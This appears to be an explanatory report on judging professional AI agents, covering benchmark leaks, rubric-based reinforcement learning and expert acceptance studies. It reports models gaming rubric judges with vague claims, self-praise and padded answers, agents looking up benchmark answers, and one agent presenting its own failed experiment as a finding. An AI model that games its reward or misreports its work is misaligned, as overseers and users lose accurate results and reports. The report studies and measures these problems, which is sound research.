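Anyone can read the answers to APEX-Agents after sharing their contact details and agreeing not to crawl the dataset or train on it. All 480 original tasks and their files are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. For version 1.1, Mercor also publishes the rubrics and gold outputs there. On its leaderboard page, Mercor describes the entire dataset as open source but also says that the full task set stays private. The claim that it stays private can't be true of version 1.1, because the public download contains all 240 tasks.

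Once the answers are published, a model may learn them in training, or an agent may look them up during the test. Mercor's conditions are meant to keep the answers out of training, but they depend on people obeying them and not reposting the files elsewhere. Agents can't look up the answers during the test because they have no web search.

Agents with web access sometimes look up answers. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) studied five agents on tests such as BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. A program flagged searches and page visits related to a benchmark, and a model checked whether the pages closely matched the question. Between 2.1% and 11.2% of runs leaked. For the agent with the highest rate, accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5% once the researchers blocked the pages. Because only 11.2% of its runs leaked, its overall score fell by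 about 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%. The other four agents lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points, and the ranking of the five didn't change.

Finding an answer online doesn't always raise an agent's score. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on public medical exams. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search, but it had scored 97% without it, so the leaks can have added only a few points. Leaks matter more on hard tests like APEX-Agents. In the medical-exam study, pages with the answer usually gave agents an advantage, while pages that only identified the benchmark or contained the question gave no consistent advantage.

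An auditor should therefore distinguish the opportunity to cheat from actual cheating. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) labels each possible leak route as open, partly open, closed or unknown, and doesn't treat an open route as proof that an agent used it. Turning off web search doesn't close every route. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that in closed systems the answers may be in the material the agent is allowed to search. Each task folder in version 1.1 contains the solution and the grader, so anyone who runs the test has to make sure the agent sees only the project files.

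Leaks through training are harder to detect because the trajectory contains no suspicious search. One test is to take away the agent's tools. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without looking anything up, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. They attribute this to GPT-5.5's broader knowledge, but memorised answers would produce the same result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination of common benchmarks has worsened sharply. It tests for contamination more directly by checking whether a model's output reproduces a test question, then whether it also reproduces the answer options and the correct answer.

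Another way to check for leaked answers is to write new tasks of the same kind and compare scores. Mercor has done this for GDPval, which it grades with a model judge. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.9% on the public tasks and 76.4% on the new ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and 68.7%. Leaked answers could explain these drops, but the new tasks could also be harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher on Mercor's additions (70.7%) than on the public questions (44.9%). Mercor sells new tasks, so it has an interest in showing that public ones have lost their value.

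Changing the inputs of an existing task avoids most of this uncertainty. If someone altered the earnings in the Kenvue files, the correct ratio would change but the task would be no harder. An agent that still gave the published ratio would almost certainly have memorised it.

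## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. An agent that lists three prices exploits one weak criterion, but a model trained this way can learn to exploit many. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in the work it is meant to measure.

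### How a score changes a model

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt, without seeing the rubric. A judge marks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted score becomes the answer's reward. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

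It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the force majeure memo, and the rubric has four equally weighted criteria. One criterion requires the memo to state that total costs rise by 12%. Memo C says only that the tariff "will significantly affect the supplier's costs", but the judge marks the criterion as met.

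| Memo | Criteria really met | Judge's score | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 50% | +0.58 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 50% | +0.58 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 75% | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 25% | −1.73 | −1.41 |

Memos A, B and C are equally good, but because of one wrong verdict, training encourages only C. The model becomes slightly more likely to write the vague sentence instead of doing the calculation. The next group will probably contain more memos like C, and the judge will credit those too. Once every memo in a group has the sentence, it stops giving any of them an advantage, but nothing removes it.

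A judge's random errors mostly cancel out over many answers, but if it makes the same error whenever a certain kind of sentence appears, the model can learn to produce that kind of sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt each time, or about a million graded answers in total. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model trained against it.

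### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. For each subject, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in one training run, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

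Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented example for one memo:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge at step 100 | Training judge at step 125 | Panel judges that reject it at step 125 |
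|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the supplier cannot invoke the clause | 10 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| States that total costs rise by 12% | 6 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| States the 20% threshold | 4 | Not met | Met | 2 of 3 |
| Names the deadline for giving notice | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 20. The second is the only one that all three panel judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. The fourth doesn't count because the training judge had already credited it at step 100.

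Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the model gained between checkpoints was credit that every panel judge rejected. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

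Part of the rise could come from an inconsistent judge, which will newly credit some criteria by accident even if the answers haven't changed. As real improvement slows, these accidents become a larger share of the new credit. But the model trained with the weak judge did get worse late in training. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

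The rate under the strong judge is harder to interpret because that judge was roughly as accurate as the panel of models checking it. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and the strong training judge scored about 80. Some of the credit the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

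Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model itself. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

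The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unaided. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

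### Three kinds of judge failure

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel denied it. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model describe why each verdict was wrong and sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented. The first two are based on the bakery memo and the third on the force majeure memo.

| Kind of failure | Share of cases | Criterion | What the memo says |
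|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Warns that the largest customer can cancel its contract and advises getting that customer's consent before the sale | It gives the warning but not the advice |
| The judge treats something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Explains why the shop leases don't count as debt | It leaves the leases out without explaining why |
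| The judge accepts a related but different claim | 29.4% | States that the clause applies only if total costs rise by more than 20% | It says the clause applies if the price of one component rises by more than 20% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Better criteria could also help. In 32.9% of all cases, the judge checked only one of two conditions in a criterion, which couldn't happen if each criterion tested a single condition.

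### A good judge can still reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. When the three panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

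| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, but its share of the criteria for what to avoid slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

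Answers that met more of the content criteria also made more claims, including more wrong ones. The proportion of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. The additional errors therefore seem to have come mainly from saying more, though the study didn't test the cause. A client who relies on a long memo is still worse off if it contains three false statements instead of one.

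The graders without a rubric still had instructions in their prompt to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. These instructions probably made them harsher on the trained model than a doctor or patient would have been. No people took part in this comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

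*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical consultations and repeated the training with several random seeds. The trained models scored 5 points higher than the untrained model on covering what an answer should include, but 28 points lower on appropriateness, which was less than half the untrained model's score. Two judges from different model families, neither given a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

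One remedy is to penalize unnecessary material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewards precision as well as coverage, which raised a combined score for the two from 28.8% to 38.6% on a medical test set. Rewards based on preferences between whole answers also improved precision, but the resulting answers covered much less of the rubric.

### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward:

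reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench in eight runs, each with one planted bias toward certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. The model started exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of the runs. In the other two, it didn't start exploiting it during training.

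The model began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, blessings were slightly more common in good answers than in poor ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until step 460 on HealthBench and step 478 on the instruction-following tasks. Habits that usually accompany good work may therefore be the most dangerous, because training rewards them from the start. In a legal memo, these could include citing many cases or using tidy headings.

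Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The self-praise model's score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7.

Models also learn to praise their own answers without anyone deliberately rewarding it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model first imitated teacher answers tailored to the rubrics, then trained on rubric scores for science questions. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for remarks about the rubric or their own correctness. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers and was told not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of another model, which had first learned from a teacher's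 guidance on its own attempts, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking by comparing answers from different stages of training. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the planted bonus. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when the hacking started differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. A real judge's biases are likely to be smaller and more mixed, so they may be harder to detect.

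### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from relying on the same weak criteria throughout training. Their method leaves out a random part of each rubric at each step, so a vague criterion such as "well organized" can't reward the same template every time. It grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

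Randomly leaving out criteria doesn't change which answers training favors on average, but it makes the reward less reliable for an answer whose lead comes from one criterion. Suppose one answer is 4 points above its group's average because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point above it on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not an established explanation.

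They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check the results on new questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
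| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% left out | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out half the criteria, known as dropout, improved scores late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, with no extra calls to the judge. But the best scores with and without dropout hardly differed. A developer who noticed the decline and stopped in time would have got most of the benefit without dropout, and even with it, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout slows the damage from training too long, which helps when a developer can't afford a strong judge to show when to stop. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using them all.

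Repeated criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late scores.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

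Models write many of the rubrics used in training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward dishonest answers. Each of its 169 main tasks demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to point out the problem.

One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. One criterion in a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model still gave full credit for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer written to exploit the rubric claimed 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

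To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score highly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded both that answer and the honest one. A rubric failed if the designed answer scored at least as well as the honest one and broke the task's rules on what the evidence supports. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5's rubrics to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's.

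On 45 harder tasks, telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered Opus 5's failure rate from 36% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%. Rubrics based on the tasks' rules about permitted claims never failed on these tasks, so sound rubrics were possible.

The exact failure rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. For the same 45 rubrics and the same answers, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 in that role, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also gives the attacker the rubric, which a model in training doesn't normally see. It shows that a weakness exists, but not how quickly a model would find it during training.

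A developer can use the same kind of attack to repair rubrics before training. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric until that answer loses credit. In one example, the original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris as France's capital but places it in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

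### From small models to frontier agents

The training experiments by Mahmoud, by Wang and Hao, and by Yang and Guo used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote single answers, mostly to medical and science questions, and didn't search files or build spreadsheets. Applying the results to the agents at the top of professional leaderboards is an inference.

The same mechanism should apply to agents, since any reward with consistent errors can teach a model to exploit them. The harm could be smaller or larger. The criteria in APEX-Agents often require one exact figure, which leaves a judge less room for generous interpretation than a criterion about explaining a medical risk. But an agent has more ways to get undeserved credit, such as copying an expected answer from a file, and a more capable model may find subtler ones.

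Scattergunning fits this pattern, but outsiders can't easily tell whether rubric training caused it, because developers rarely publish their training rewards.

### Companies that sell both training data and tests

Several companies that publish professional benchmarks also sell expert-written data for training models. In *Frontier data for frontier AI*, Mercor, which runs APEX-Agents, offers benchmarks, evaluation environments and human datasets, and says its users include the top five AI labs. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced funding that valued the company at $20 billion. He writes that its work for AI labs and for other businesses draws on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure.

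Most of Mercor's income comes from the companies whose models it tests. The Information reported that developers of foundation models provided about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of the report (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). The summary names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers.

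The same summary lists Scale AI and Surge AI as sellers of training data and evaluations. Scale AI published PRBench. Surge AI publishes *DAYJOB*, whose tax edition has 50 simulated client environments, on the same website where it advertises training services and off-the-shelf products. Mahmoud and most of the researchers behind *Rubric Dropout* work for Scale AI, so some of the best evidence that training on rubrics can go wrong comes from a company that sells them.

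These business ties can affect a score even if no test tasks leak and no one is dishonest. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and one buys thousands of training tasks from the company behind a benchmark. The tasks don't overlap with the test, but the same experts wrote both and have the same habits about which assumptions to state and how to round. The buyer's model will probably score higher on that benchmark even if clients would find the two models equally useful. Some of its advantage may also be real skill, since the training tasks are meant to provide realistic practice.

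A benchmark also advertises training data. Low scores show labs that their models need more training, and a rise after training shows that the data works. In February 2026, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues at Mercor presented a model's legal score on APEX-Agents as a result of training on more data. But Mercor's measures against scattergunning lowered some models' scores, which is hard to explain as favoring customers.

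The most useful disclosure would be a list of the ranked models that were trained on data from the benchmark's maker. Without that list, readers can still check whether a model's lead holds on similar tasks from a company that didn't supply its training data. A lead that appears only on the supplier's benchmark may reflect familiarity with how that company writes and grades tasks.

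## How rubric scores compare with judgements of whole pieces of work

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained met more of its rubrics' criteria than the untrained model did, but judges who didn't have the rubrics usually preferred the untrained model's answers. Agents' benchmark scores could differ in a similar way from the opinions of people who would use their work. Several groups have tested this by asking professionals whether the finished work as a whole is as good as a human's, or whether a client or manager would accept it.

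### Expert comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, presents a set of tasks that OpenAI designed to cover a broad range of office work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 mostly digital occupations within them that had the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one, the agent acts as supervisor of a private investigation firm and has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

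An expert in the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and its files, then ranking unlabelled deliverables from models and a professional. Each model attempted each public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

In 2025, the experts judged that 47.6% of the deliverables by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, were at least as good as the professional's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, the highest official score at the time. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval with a model judge. As Brand and Burnham point out, this version compares agents only with each other, so it can't measure how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

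These figures include ties, which makes them look a little better than they are. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. A model that was only as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would win or tie on 57% of tasks, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that level. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored almost as high, at 71%, but with 50% wins and 21% ties. It led the professionals by 21 points (50% against 29%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.2 Pro (60% against 26%).

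A win shows that an expert preferred the model's work to one professional's version, but not that a client would accept it. A client might have rejected both versions, or been happy with the one that lost.

The comparisons revealed faults that a rubric about content could easily miss. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and check them, which removed all the squares. The prompt and some changes to the harness together raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points.

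The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert biased for or against AI could have judged the work differently because of these clues.

Because expert grading is so expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to compare deliverables. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap in accuracy may be larger than those figures suggest. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

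p² + (1 − p)²

If every comparison had a right answer and graders made errors independently, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time. An automated grader that agrees with these experts 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, or 7 to 8 points less often than an expert. But some disagreements are probably matters of taste with no right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

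### Paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Most of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are work that freelancers had already done for pay, whereas GDPval's tasks resemble professional work. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. After cleaning and review, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The projects took a human 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

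The agent receives the client's brief and input files. Trained evaluators then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is also better overall.

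The automation rate is the share of projects that received the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first tried using a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They also found that trained evaluators could spot major problems fairly quickly without working through a long list of criteria.

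The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but this is weak evidence that they would pick out the same few successes. Almost every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree on 95% of them.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had charged, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, sorted the failed submissions by type:

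| Problem | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Quality below what a client would accept | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed deliverables | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, unusable or empty files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some submissions had several problems. In one project, a jeweller's client wanted a different diamond cut in an existing picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and generated two new ones, which looked amateurish and didn't show the same ring.

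A rubric could have caught many of these failures, so the low automation rate doesn't mean that rubrics would have given most of these deliverables high marks. It is easy to write a criterion for a missing source file, an empty folder or a video that stops halfway, and a programmatic check could find some of these problems. For the ring, an expert could have required the new image to match the original in everything but the diamond. Amateurish work, the most common problem, is harder to define in advance.

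The best score then rose quickly. The figures for July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for November from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column gives the approximate 95% sampling error for 240 projects.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | ±2.0 points |
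| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | ±2.5 points |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | ±4.6 points |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | ±6.2 points |

Chance can't explain a rise of this size, but better harnesses explain part of it. In the first round, agents had an hour per project and little useful software. Brand and Burnham report that the developers later installed more programs and greatly extended the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% under the new conditions, which suggests that most of the later rise came from better models. But the July results also used a further improved harness, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

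The newest models' scores also differ a good deal. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that complex benchmarks such as GDPval are a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave models some of his own work tasks, and they failed all of them.

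The larger test in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that six models received about the same context as a new employee would, along with their own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) is especially useful because it combines a rubric with a judgement of the whole work. The rubric contains the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

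Two failures show what the missing 35% could involve. In a pilot experiment that involved testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

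Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into practical experiments.

Epoch originally included a basic chart-making task, but removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this one task in its daily work.

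Removing the chart task makes the models' published result look worse. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks, and all tasks counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68%, with one task accepted. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once a model can do them, little or none of the models' work on the remaining tasks will ever be accepted. The list of dropped tasks would then be a better measure of progress than the score.

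In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's employee standard. That same month, Fable 5.2 had an automation rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a freelance client wants a finished item that fits the brief, whereas Epoch wants work that fits its own style and research standards. Epoch also used only about 11 tasks, and an agent that produced acceptable work a fifth of the time would still have a 9% chance of failing all 11. An agent with a 41% success rate would have only a 0.3% chance of doing so, so Epoch's tasks or standards were probably harder for Fable 5.2 than the freelance projects.

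### Why 65% of the criteria is not 65% of the way to automation

Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, whether in time or in difficulty. One reason is that models may meet the easier criteria first. Criteria such as "the report has a title" and "the experiment can answer the research question" might count equally, but meeting the second can take days of thought.

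Another reason is that someone has to find and fix the failures. Suppose a research task would take an employee 10 hours. An agent's report meets 13 of 20 criteria, or 65%, and the employee needs 2 hours to check it. The time saved depends on what is wrong with the report:

| What the seven failures involve | Checking | Repair | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, layout and missing caveats | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 7 hours |
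| A wrong interpretation of sound data | 2 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| A faulty experiment that has to start again | 2 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours | −2 hours |

All three reports have the same score, but the employee would have been better off without the last one. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment was probably closer to the last report than to the first, because nobody could recover the missing answers by editing the text.

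Acceptance gives a more useful estimate of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed a procedure in which an expert tries the model, checks the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With one attempt, and ignoring the time the model takes, the expert can expect to spend

checking time + (1 − acceptance rate) × time to do the task alone

The expert saves time on average if the acceptance rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time to do the task alone. For a 7-hour task that takes 1 hour to check, the threshold is 14%. At an acceptance rate of 47.6%, the expert would spend an average of 4.7 hours instead of 7. For a 29-hour project that takes 2 hours to check, the threshold is 7%. The expert would lose time with an agent whose acceptance rate is 2.5%, but at 41.3% the average would fall from 29 hours to 19.

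So an agent can save a lot of work long before it could replace anyone. But this calculation assumes that the expert notices every serious fault. If a report looks plausible but its conclusion is wrong, as in the experiment with the low output limit, the harm from missing the error could outweigh all the time saved.

Like a full-pass rate, acceptance can change much faster than the share of criteria met. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets 20 requirements, and an agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. An agent that meets 83% of the requirements would have about 2.4% of its projects accepted, and one that meets 96% would have about 44% accepted. A 13-point improvement on the rubric could produce a rise in acceptance as large as the one on the Remote Labor Index. The rise would be less steep if the requirements were correlated.

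### Worker ratings at MIT

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured acceptance across far more occupations. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each job. They used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, then wrote two specific examples of each. The study tested more than 40 models, and five of them answered each example.

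People with experience in the relevant job rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how they thought a manager would see them. Answers rated 1 to 3 are not useful, and those rated 4 to 6 need edits. The top three ratings are for answers that need no edits:

- 7: good enough to be minimally sufficient
- 8: of average quality
- 9: of superior quality

Mertens and colleagues mainly count an answer as a success if its rating is at least 7. About 60% of more than 17,000 ratings met that standard. This average covers models from Llama 2, which was already old, to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the best models of the time did better. For tasks that take a person 3 to 4 hours, the success rate of frontier models rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

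The three no-edit ratings make it possible to see how much the standard matters when the work stays the same. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the ratings give these success rates:

| Standard, with no edits | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 63% | 56% |
| At least average quality | 52% | 45% |
| Superior quality | 28% | 24% |

For a one-hour task, requiring superior rather than minimally sufficient work lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points. Making the task eight times longer lowers it by only 7 points at the minimal standard. Success at the minimal standard also varied by kind of job, from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

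These rates are probably higher than they would be for professional projects in general. The tasks all involve text, and the researchers selected them because a language model seemed likely to help. The raters also had to imagine a manager's reaction, and they might check a budget summary more carefully if they were sending it to a client under their own name.

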